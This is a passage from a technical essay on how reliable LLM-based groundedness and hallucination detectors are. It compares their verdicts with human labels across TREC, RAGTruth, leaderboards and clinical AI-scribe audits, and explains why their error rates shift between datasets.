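The TREC 2024 assessors compared answers from 45 systems, sentence by sentence, with the first passage each sentence cited. They graded the support as full, partial or none, and GPT-4o graded the same pairs. For 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch. For another 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

Thakur and colleagues published the full table of matches and mismatches, from which the other rates here follow:

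| | Assessors worked from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same grade of three | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Sentences without full support that GPT-4o called fully supported | 27% | 21% |
| Fully supported sentences that GPT-4o marked down | 25% | 14% |

GPT-4o worked the same way in both conditions, but its apparent error rates were lower when the assessors could see its labels. The topics differed between conditions, which may explain part of the change. Seeing a label may also have drawn the assessors' attention to evidence they would have missed, or led them to accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. A judge will probably look better on a test set made by people editing its labels than on one labeled by independent readers.

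GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors who worked from scratch. It found no support for 1,211 of the 6,742 sentences, while the assessors found none for 2,338. Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On the topics where the original assessors had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the assessor 31% of the time, and with neither in nearly a fifth of cases. Labeling from scratch makes this check fairer than an adjudication in which the reader sees only the model's reasons, but one person's labels aren't enough to establish which side was right.

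GPT-4o and the human assessors made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes treated related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent, or ignored the end of a sentence. Assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic.

A newer judge has not clearly done better on this kind of grading. GPT-5.4 had a weighted kappa of 0.40 in *Unjamming Deferrals*, also on a three-point scale. GPT-4o's kappa with the TREC assessors who worked from scratch, calculated the same way, is about 0.43. The texts and raters were different, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is the weaker judge.

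Which people do the labelling can matter more than which model does the judging. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared judges with SummEval's experts and with its crowd workers separately. These are the correlations for consistency with the article, the rating closest to groundedness:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B judge with the experts | 0.605 |
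| Qwen2.5-32B judge with the crowd workers | 0.025 |
| Experts with the crowd workers | 0.006 |
| One crowd worker with the other four | 0.628 |

The crowd workers agreed with one another fairly well, so they weren't answering at random. But their scores depended on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which of the 16 systems had written it. Averaged over all four qualities that people rated, the judge's agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while its agreement with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.06.

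Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. They agreed with one another partly because they could see each other's scores in a second round of rating. Still, ratings that don't distinguish between systems can't show whether a detector does. High agreement among annotators doesn't make their ratings a reliable test, because they can agree while rating something other than groundedness.

### RAGTruth and three judges that flagged nearly everything

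RAGTruth's test set has 2,700 texts, and annotators marked at least one passage as unsupported in 943 of them. For *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained versions of Llama 2 on RAGTruth's training set and tested them on these texts. Their best detector, with 13 billion parameters, had an F1 of 79.6%. It correctly flagged 740 of the 943 texts with unsupported passages (78%) and wrongly flagged 176 of the other 1,757 (10%).

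That was the best of five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. One of the other four produced no usable results, as did one of five runs with a smaller model. Among the usable runs, the larger model averaged 78.8 and the smaller one 74.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Papers that report a single training run may therefore overstate how well a method works.

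The researchers then tried to repair the 916 texts that the best detector had flagged. They split each into claims, had Qwen2.5-32B check every claim against the source, and handled the rejected claims in three ways: deleting them, replacing them with words from the source where possible, or having a model rewrite them. Three judges then read the original and repaired texts. On the originals, where human labels exist, the judges did badly:

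| Judge | Cohen's kappa with the labels | Faulty texts flagged | Clean texts passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.317 | 98% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.203 | 94% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.029 | over 99% | 2.3% |

Based on the published counts, the judges missed very few faulty texts, but only because they flagged almost every text. Their raw agreement with the human labels was between 80% and 84%, and a judge that flagged every text would have scored 81%.

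The 176 clean texts were ones that a detector had already wrongly flagged, about a tenth of all the clean texts in the test set, so these figures don't show how the judges would do on RAGTruth as a whole. If Qwen judged 90% of the other clean texts correctly, its overall specificity would be about 84%. Some of the 176 may also contain errors that the annotators missed.

Qwen looked better when it checked one claim at a time. On the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the annotators' marks, it caught 86% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 27% of the rest, with an AUROC of 0.881. But only 40% of its flags were correct, because only 17% of the claims were unsupported. As a result, the repair process edited 83.5% of the clean texts.

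### Why a ranking can survive when the levels are wrong

Despite their poor agreement with the labels, all three judges put the repair methods in the same order. This table gives the share of texts that each judge flagged, with some entries calculated from the published differences:

| Judge | Before repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
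| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Deletion cut the share of faulty texts by 39 percentage points as measured by Qwen and by 4 as measured by Gemma. Neither figure reliably estimates how much the repairs helped, but the order could still be right.

A judge flags some faulty texts and some sound ones. If *p* is the true share of faulty texts, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share it flags is:

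flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

If a judge's sensitivity *s* is higher than its false-alarm rate *f*, and both stay the same across systems, the judge flags a larger share of texts from systems that produce more faulty ones. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and three systems produce faulty texts 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. The judge will flag 23%, 26% and 32% of their texts. All three rates are too high and the differences between them are too small, but the order is correct.

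The ranking of the systems can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. If the worst system writes in a plain style that causes false alarms only 10% of the time, the judge will flag 24% of its texts, and that system will appear better than the one with half as many faulty texts.

Averaging over many texts also makes rankings more reliable than single verdicts. Thakur and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When assessors worked from scratch, tau between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.47 to 0.54 for individual answers, depending on the measure of support, and 0.88 to 0.89 for whole systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, which ranked systems much as the NIST assessors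 did but differed from them more on individual topics.

Closer agreement on individual sentences doesn't guarantee closer agreement on system rankings. When the TREC assessors could see GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with it more often, but tau for the system rankings was lower, at 0.79 to 0.82. That condition had fewer topics, so chance had more influence on each system's average.

In the repair study, the judges' error rates changed. According to the formula, the share of texts flagged can never fall below the false-alarm rate, even if every text is sound. Yet Qwen flagged 74% of the clean texts before repair and only 54% of all texts after deletion. The other two judges also flagged a smaller share of all texts after deletion than of clean texts before it. Deletion must have made the judges less likely to flag sound text, probably because shorter texts contain less to flag.

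All three judges could also be responding to length, so their agreement on the order is weak evidence. Deletion left 64% of the original text and rewriting left 80%, and replacement fell between them in the number of claims kept. Even a judge that objected to sentences at random would tend to prefer the shortest version. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a repair system can improve its score simply by deleting more.

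### What public leaderboards can measure

Leaderboards depend on rankings holding up in this way. Vectara's older leaderboard used HHEM-2.1-Open on articles with a median length of about 217 words. Vectara keeps the articles for its newer leaderboard private. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara's current version uses HHEM-2.3 on more than 7,700 articles of up to 24,000 words and was last updated in May 2026. Private articles are harder for developers to train on, but outsiders can't label them to check the detector.

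FaithBench allows a partial check of the older leaderboard, because people labelled summaries by ten of the models on it. In the original paper's table, the human labels and the leaderboard disagree about which model is better in 5 of the 45 pairs. Tamber and colleagues counted 16 such disagreements for the same ten models, and 6 for FaithJudge. They combined the annotators' labels differently, and the leaderboard may have changed between the two papers. FaithBench has only 75 articles, all chosen for being contentious, so neither the 5 nor the 16 is a firm estimate of how well the leaderboard ranks models.

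FaithJudge now has a leaderboard too, with o3-mini as the judge. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists these hallucination rates, among others:

| Model | Rate |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% |

On FaithBench, the same judge wrongly flagged 13% of clean summaries, twice the total rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the leaderboard. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on the leaderboard, which also includes RAGTruth tasks, but nobody knows how much lower without human labels for the new models' answers. The large gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B probably reflects a real difference. The gap of less than half a point between the two Gemini models doesn't show which is better. None of the percentages reliably estimates how often a model makes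 unsupported claims.

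## Why error rates change from one dataset to another

A detector's error rates depend partly on the texts it checks. In tests by Godbole and Jia, GPT-4 Turbo missed 14.5% of the unsupported claims in one dataset and 71.2% in another. Error rates vary like this partly because some unsupported claims are much harder to catch than others, and the proportion of hard ones differs between datasets.

### Error rates as weighted averages

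Sort the unsupported claims in a dataset into k types. Let wᵢ be the share of them that belong to type i, and sᵢ the share of type i that the detector flags. The overall sensitivity is then:

sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Because the weights add up to 1, overall sensitivity falls when the hard types become more common, even if the detector detects each type at the same rate as before. Specificity is likewise a weighted average over the types of supported claim. Suppose a detector passes 98% of supported claims that nearly copy the source and 80% of those that paraphrase it. Its specificity is 96% if one supported claim in ten is a paraphrase, and 89% if half are.

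Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, published figures that fit this formula. They tested GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, against five decision models, which choose between fixed labels and give each a probability without writing any text. One of the five comes from the search company Perplexity. On RAGTruth, whose annotators had graded each unsupported passage as evident or subtle, Perplexity's model flagged 71% of the 866 texts with evident errors and 42% of the 77 texts with only subtle ones. GPT-6 Sol flagged 95% and 78%. The first row below uses RAGTruth's own mixture, and the other rows show what the formula gives for harder ones:

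| Faulty texts with only subtle errors | Sensitivity of Perplexity's model | Sensitivity of GPT-6 Sol |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 69% | 94% |
| 40% | 59% | 88% |
| 80% | 48% | 81% |

The number of errors in a text also affects how likely a detector is to flag it. Perplexity's model flagged 57% of the texts with one marked passage and 96% of those with three or more, so a detector looks better on a dataset whose generator makes more errors per text.

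Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test is wrong most often on people near the line between sick and healthy, so its measured accuracy depends on how many of them a study includes. In their invented example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers try it on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the clinic figures, but 50% of the time based on the general-population figures.

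A benchmark of planted errors can resemble the first study if the errors are blatant and the other texts are clean. The way researchers plant an error greatly affects how often models catch it. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could find contradictions that other researchers had planted within a document. Perplexity's model caught 91% of the contradictions made by inserting a sentence and 32% of those made by replacing one. GPT-6 Sol caught 93% and 53%, respectively.

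### Five detectors on 14 datasets

Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models on LLM-AggreFact, splitting RAGTruth into its four parts to make 14 datasets. GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck 7B did best, with average balanced accuracies of 76.9% and 76.7%. Their error rates on six of the datasets show how little those averages reveal:

| Dataset | GPT-4 Turbo: misses | GPT-4 Turbo: false alarms | MiniCheck 7B: misses | MiniCheck 7B: false alarms |
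|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FactCheck-GPT | 14.5% | 25.6% | 9.3% | 35.3% |
| Reveal | 16.1% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| WiCE | 25.6% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| ExpertQA | 46.9% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 59.3% | 3.7% | 47.5% | 8.4% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 71.2% | 2.2% | 69.5% | 6.0% |

The two detectors mostly do badly on the same datasets, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the data. Some of the variation may come from the labels. AggreFact-CNN has only 59 unsupported summaries in this test, and Seo and colleagues removed more than half of the "unsupported" labels when they cleaned their own sample of that dataset, so many of the apparent misses there could be correct verdicts.

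The two detectors have nearly opposite error rates on ExpertQA, and they also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both detectors flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. Two developers studying the same system's errors with different detectors could therefore work from very different lists.

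Two detectors can have low overlap in the texts they flag and still largely agree about which texts look worst. On RAGTruth, Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol have the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, but make opposite errors. Perplexity's model misses 31.5% of the faulty texts and wrongly flags 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol misses 5.9% and wrongly flags 28.8%. The rates and error overlaps that Liu and colleagues report imply that Perplexity's model flagged about 700 texts and that GPT-6 Sol flagged about 1,390, including nearly all of those 700. Although the overlap is only about 50%, the two behave much like one detector with two thresholds. Godbole and Jia's overlap figures don't distinguish detectors that differ in strictness from detectors that disagree about which texts look worst.

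### How claim errors distort a system's error rate

People often use a detector to estimate how many unsupported claims a system produces. Godbole and Jia compared these estimates with human labels. The next table covers one of the summarising systems in TofuEval, whose two parts contain summaries of media interviews (MediaSum) and council meetings (MeetingBank). A summary counts as unsupported if any of its claims is unsupported.

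| Labels from | MediaSum: claims | MediaSum: summaries | MeetingBank: claims | MeetingBank: summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human annotators | 19.2% | 49.0% | 14.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% | 15.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.7% | 37.5% | 35.4% | 60.6% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 15.7% | 40.4% | 17.2% | 38.5% |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 24.8% | 64.4% | 23.9% | 49.0% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% | 35.8% | 61.5% |

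*Share of the system's claims and summaries labelled unsupported.*

GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate for claims is 6 points too low on TofuEval's interviews and 21 points too high on its meetings. A user who had checked it on only one half of the dataset would have wrongly expected an error in the same direction on the other half.

An estimate of the share of unsupported claims can also be right by accident, because misses lower it and false alarms raise it. Across all the systems in MeetingBank, GPT-4 Turbo missed 29.8% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 7.8% of the supported ones. About 18% of the claims were unsupported, so the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, GPT-4 Turbo would report about 11% for a system with 5% unsupported claims.

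Errors in the estimate usually grow when the unit changes from a claim to a whole response. If every summary contains three claims and errors are independent, a claim-level rate of 19.2% means that 47% of summaries contain at least one unsupported claim, while a rate of 6.3% means that 18% do. The gap therefore grows from 13 points to 29. The actual gap for GPT-4 Turbo on the interviews was 30 points.

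The size of the error can also depend on which system wrote the text. On RAGTruth's recent-news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among the small models by 7.3 points, but the lowest among GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 by only 0.8 points. This difference would exaggerate the advantage of the larger models.

Godbole and Jia also tested whether pairs of systems had significantly different error rates, first using the human labels and then using each detector's labels. Across the datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels for 26% of pairs, and MiniCheck 7B's did for 20%. In the interview summaries, for example, none of the 15 pairs differed significantly under the human labels, but five did under GPT-4 Turbo's. In the meeting summaries, five pairs differed significantly under the human labels. The test found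 two of these differences using GPT-4 Turbo's labels and none using MiniCheck 7B's.

Godbole and Jia call these cases "wrong", which is a strong word. When the human labels showed that one system was significantly better, no detector's labels showed the reverse. But a team that relies on a detector could still announce an improvement that isn't there or drop a change that worked.

### Copied wording and distant evidence

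Detectors tend to pass claims that share the source's wording. Godbole and Jia measured this with the fraction of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source. Take the notice about the Millbrook footbridge, which closed on 3 March:

- "The Millbrook footbridge closed on 3 May after inspectors found rust in two of its cables." This is wrong, but 13 of its 15 word pairs come straight from the notice.
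- "Corrosion turned up in a pair of cables." This is right, and none of its word pairs appear in the notice.

In the tests on summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when those claims shared little wording with it. A detector that relied on shared wording would make both kinds of error.

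This pattern could arise even if wording doesn't drive the verdicts, because an unsupported claim that copies almost every word of its source can only contain a small error, and small errors are hard for any reader to spot. Godbole and Jia cite better evidence from an experiment by Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace, who found that they could manipulate detectors' scores by rewording claims without changing their meaning. Whatever the cause, a detector will miss more unsupported claims in text that copies heavily and raise more false alarms in text that paraphrases.

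Detectors that read a source in pieces raise false alarms when a claim depends on evidence from distant parts of the source, as with the claim about the Dunmore viaduct. Godbole and Jia measured this effect by running MiniCheck 7B, which can read long sources whole, once on full sources and once on pieces of up to 500 tokens.

On WiCE, splitting the sources into pieces raised the false-alarm rate from 15.7% to 35.7% and lowered the miss rate from 13.7% to 9.8%. On FactCheck-GPT, neither rate changed, presumably because the sources were already short enough. Splitting did the most harm to verdicts on claims whose wording came from several pieces. On 8 of 11 datasets, it changed more than 10% of the verdicts on such claims from supported to unsupported, and fewer than 5% from unsupported to supported.

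A detector that has to read long sources in pieces will therefore probably raise more false alarms on hundred-page records than it did in tests on short articles. Long sources can also cause other problems, even for a detector that reads them whole, but this experiment doesn't measure those.

### When the generator makes fewer errors

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) shows how a detector can look well calibrated on a benchmark and still do poorly on text from better generators. The paper's probe reads the hidden states of a separate model, the observer, as it processes the source, the question and the finished answer, so the probe doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. The probe averages these states over the answer's tokens at one middle layer. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then converts the average into a probability that the answer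 contains something unsupported.

The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth texts and tried four observers. AUROC on the test set ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. The probabilities were also usable, differing from the actual frequency of errors by 7 to 9 percentage points on average. The default threshold of 0.5 gave close to the best possible F1.

These results are for the whole test set, in which 34.9% of the texts contain an error. The error rate varies by generator, from 9.3% for GPT-4 and 10.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 55.8% for Mistral 7B. With the largest observer, F1 was 0.763 on the whole set but only about 0.40 on GPT-4's texts and on GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

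The rarity of errors probably accounts for most of that fall. If the probe's precision and sensitivity were both about 76% on the whole set, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give an F1 of about 0.52 on texts with a 10% error rate. But the probe also ranked these texts less well, with an AUROC of 0.811 for GPT-4 and 0.824 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rarity alone doesn't lower AUROC. The GPT-4 estimate is rough because only 42 of its texts contained an error.

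Mixing texts from the six generators raises the headline AUROC to 0.894, compared with an average of 0.857 when each generator is evaluated separately. Many comparisons in the mixed set pair a faulty text from a weak generator with a sound one from GPT-4, and a detector can get these right by treating the weak generator's style as a sign of error.

The training set included text from all six generators, so unfamiliar text isn't the explanation. Leaving one generator out lowered the probe's AUROC by at most about 0.02. Rathmayr and colleagues advise setting a new threshold for texts with a different error rate.

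Perplexity's decision model shows a much larger drop on the same generators. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on texts from the Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B but 54% on texts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Liu and colleagues. When limited to wrongly flagging at most 10% of the sound GPT texts, it caught only 8% to 18% of the faulty ones, compared with 42% of texts with only subtle errors and 57% of texts with a single marked passage. Neither attribute alone therefore explains the drop. The weighted average is exact only for the types it includes, and a new generator can produce errors within each type that are harder to detect. GPT-6 Sol showed no such drop, scoring 80% on the GPT texts and 78% on the Llama 2 texts.

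Error rates can also change between datasets that involve the same task. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval without retraining. On HaluEval, AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for answers to questions, but for summaries it was 0.643 to 0.704, down from 0.770 to 0.838 on RAGTruth. Some of this drop may come from HaluEval's labels, since many of the summaries labeled "supported" seem to contain unsupported sentences.

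### A type of error the detector hardly sees

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, looked for invented figures in summaries of financial texts. Their detector is a set of rules that match patterns of words and numbers and look for them in the source. Two annotators checked it on summaries that several versions of a language model had written for 50 samples. Where the annotators agreed with each other, the detector made these errors:

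| Invented content | Example | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 7 of 54 (13.0%) |
| Magnitude without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 2 of 53 (3.8%) |
| Implied quantity | "revenue increased" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 9 of 75 (12.0%) |

Suppose an audit covers only the first two kinds of error. The detector will miss about 6% of invented figures if nine in ten include a currency, but 42% if only one in ten does. A change in house style from "USD 3.3 billion" to "3.3 billion" could alone cause this increase.

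The misses were also concentrated in one kind of source, with 32 of the 34 missed magnitudes in summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts. In the main experiment, the detector reported a 0% rate of such errors on these texts for all three models, so anyone who read only the automatic results would conclude that the models made no such errors there.

The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small and because dropping the cases on which the annotators disagreed probably removed some of the hardest ones. The annotators also disagreed about whether "USD 3.3 billion" counts as a bare magnitude as well as a currency amount, so the detector may have caught some of the "missed" figures under the other category. A language model used as a judge might not have the same blind spot, but any detector can have one, and its output won't reveal it.

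### Changes in the scoring

Reported accuracy can change even when the texts and the verdicts stay the same. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat a score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark, because the benchmark also determines the unit of text, the labels and the measure. To show the effect of the measure, they used 154 English texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated words. They treated each person's marks in turn as the detector's output and compared them with the other people's marks.

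When each person's marks were compared with the words that most of the others had marked, the average F1 was 0.65 if the measure counted shared characters and 0.29 if it counted only identical passages. The 0.29 fell to 0.07 when the comparison was with every word that anyone else had marked. Belikova and Rykov propose a new measure that counts any mark inside a reference passage as correct, and it gave 0.75 for that last comparison. They recommend it only alongside other measures, because marking a single character in each passage is enough for a perfect score. The score of a detector that marks words could change by just as much between two benchmarks that differ in these ways, even if the detector made no new mistakes.

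### What to assume before a local check

When a new domain has no human labels, the range of a detector's error rates across existing datasets is a better guide than any average. In Godbole and Jia's tables, GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck 7B both have a median miss rate of about 29%, but their rates on individual datasets range from 9% to 71%. Their median false-alarm rates are 7% and 10%, with individual datasets ranging from 2% to 47%. Error rates in a new domain could fall outside these ranges.

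It is reasonable to assume that a flag means something. Both detectors did better than chance on all 14 datasets, so a flagged claim was more likely to be unsupported than one that passed. The share of claims flagged means much less. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo flags 20% of the claims in a new collection. The true share of unsupported claims depends on which dataset the collection resembles:

| If GPT-4 Turbo's error rates are the same as on | True share of unsupported claims |
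|---|---:|
| WiCE | 9% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 20% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 44% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 67% |

An auditor who knows the texts may be able to predict how a detector's errors will differ from those on a typical benchmark. The detector will probably miss more unsupported claims if the texts copy heavily from the source or come from a careful generator. It will probably raise more false alarms if the texts paraphrase the source, or if the source is long and the detector reads it in pieces. The auditor can't tell from these features how much the error rates will change, and a single document can have features that suggest different changes.

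Newer judges may vary less. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth stayed between 78% and 82% across three tasks and three groups of generators. But this result comes from one benchmark, and balanced accuracy can stay steady while the two error rates change in opposite directions. The model's stated confidence can't replace a check either, because Liu and colleagues found that it was at least 90% for 69% of the model's mistakes across five kinds of error.

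When an auditor collects local labels, a random sample may contain few of the difficult cases. Godbole and Jia suggest sampling claims that share different amounts of wording with the source, and testing some that draw on distant parts of a long source. The auditor then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the real material, as in the formula for sensitivity, because a simple average would reflect the mix of cases the auditor chose.

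## Clinical notes

AI scribes draft notes for patients' records from the audio or transcript of a consultation. A clinician is supposed to check and sign each draft. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the scribe wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose. The transcript contradicts the note, so a groundedness detector should flag it. But most of the note's words come from the transcript, and detectors miss the most errors in such text.

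### How often notes contain errors

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low figure matches the one in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025). Fifty doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from machine-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They also found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. All seven authors list Tortus AI, a vendor, as an affiliation.

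Error rates vary partly because they can be measured per sentence or per note. If a note has 20 sentences and errors are independent, an error rate of 1.47% per sentence means that 26% of notes contain at least one error.

That is close to what Fox and colleagues found in their August 2026 census of three commercial scribes, which counted notes instead of sentences. They put 142 consultations through the scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actor patients, simulated encounters and scenarios that the researchers had written. Counting the errors took three steps:

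1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 candidates.
2. The same model rated their importance, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, and a third model settled disagreements. This panel upheld 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors after merging duplicates.

At least one upheld finding was in 177 notes (31.3%). Some of these errors might not occur in a hospital, because the scribes had no patient record. For instance, when a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

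About 63% of the findings were added or wrong content, which a groundedness detector should flag, and 23% were omissions. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. A detector that looks for a matching passage in the transcript could easily mark that claim as grounded.

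### How the review standard changes the count

Each model on the panel had instructions to reject a candidate error if there was any defensible reason to. To measure how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again under a lenient instruction, which was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The evidence and the model's settings stayed the same.

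| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, told to refute | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld every error that the panel had upheld and added 889 more. The two reviews therefore agree on the most certain errors but set different thresholds for upholding the rest. The share of candidates upheld rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% to 88.5%. The panel was most willing to uphold errors that it could settle from the transcript. Across the census, it upheld 32.2% of the candidate dose or measurement errors but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions, which require a judgement about what belongs in a note.

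A detector's apparent accuracy would depend on where this line is drawn. If a detector flagged 40% of the 115 notes, at most about 70% of its flags could be right under the panel's labels, because only 27.8% of the notes contain an error by that standard. Under the lenient labels, all its flags could be right, but it would catch at most 41% of the faulty notes.

Review by clinicians doesn't settle which standard is correct. Sebastian Fox, the lead author and a physician, and a clinician with no part in the study each reviewed a mixture of upheld and rejected candidates without knowing which were which. Between them they confirmed 32 of the 33 upheld errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine. That suggests the panel was too strict by clinical standards, at least for candidates it had rated as important, since all 13 were in that group. It could also mean that clinicians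 tend to accept any error they are shown, because the two rejected only one of 46 items.

The definition of support matters as much in clinical text as it did in the example of George Harrison's age. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a documentation vendor in which counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. They also cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24.

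### Checking claims against a patient's record

*VeriFact* checks claims against all the notes in a patient's record, which is a harder source to work with than a transcript. It breaks the record into facts, finds up to 50 that seem relevant to a claim and has Llama 3.1 70B label the claim. In one example, a machine-written summary said a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that the intubation was for a procedure, and VeriFact rejected the claim. Retrieving more facts improved agreement with clinicians more than changing any other setting did, and agreement was still improving at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed.

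The test set has 13,290 claims about 100 hospital patients. Three clinicians labelled each claim, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. A majority vote, with further review where needed, gave the reference label. On single-fact claims from machine-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the reference label 88.8% of the time, about as often as clinicians agreed with one another. On whole sentences from those summaries, it agreed with the label 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. A later version of the paper reports 93.2% for the best configuration.

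These percentages mostly reflect claims that the record supports. On machine-written claims that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported", clinicians agreed with each other only 31% to 34% of the time. When three raters split two to one, one pair in three agrees, so agreement would be 33% if every claim split that way. Clinicians can't have been unanimous about many of these claims unless three-way splits were also common. The reference labels are therefore least reliable for the claims an auditor wants to find, and overall agreement doesn't show how many of those claims VeriFact missed.

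VeriFact also did worse on summaries that clinicians had written, matching the reference label on about 79% of claims even when the researchers merged "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" into one label. The clinicians who wrote the summaries knew things that weren't in the available record, such as what the patient had told them at the bedside. Correct additions could also look unsupported when a clinician edits a machine-written draft. False claims can look supported when the record itself is wrong, because VeriFact treats everything in it as true, including old mistakes that staff have copied from note to note.

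### A benchmark with known omissions

An auditor of clinical notes also has to look for omissions, which aren't failures of groundedness, because a missing allergy can do as much harm as an invented one. Finding them requires reversing the groundedness check, by taking a fact from the transcript and looking for it in the note.

In a companion to the census, also published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested whether judges can do this. Fox works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and the researchers designed one of the two best-performing methods. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts.

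The obvious approach would have been to compare notes with the clinician-written reference notes that come with public collections of consultations. But those notes had an average of 10.7 material discrepancies with the transcript in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some turned a tentative remark, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a definite diagnosis. These counts also depend on the standard of the audit, but a reference with even a few such errors would mislabel many correct notes. The researchers therefore built their own test notes:

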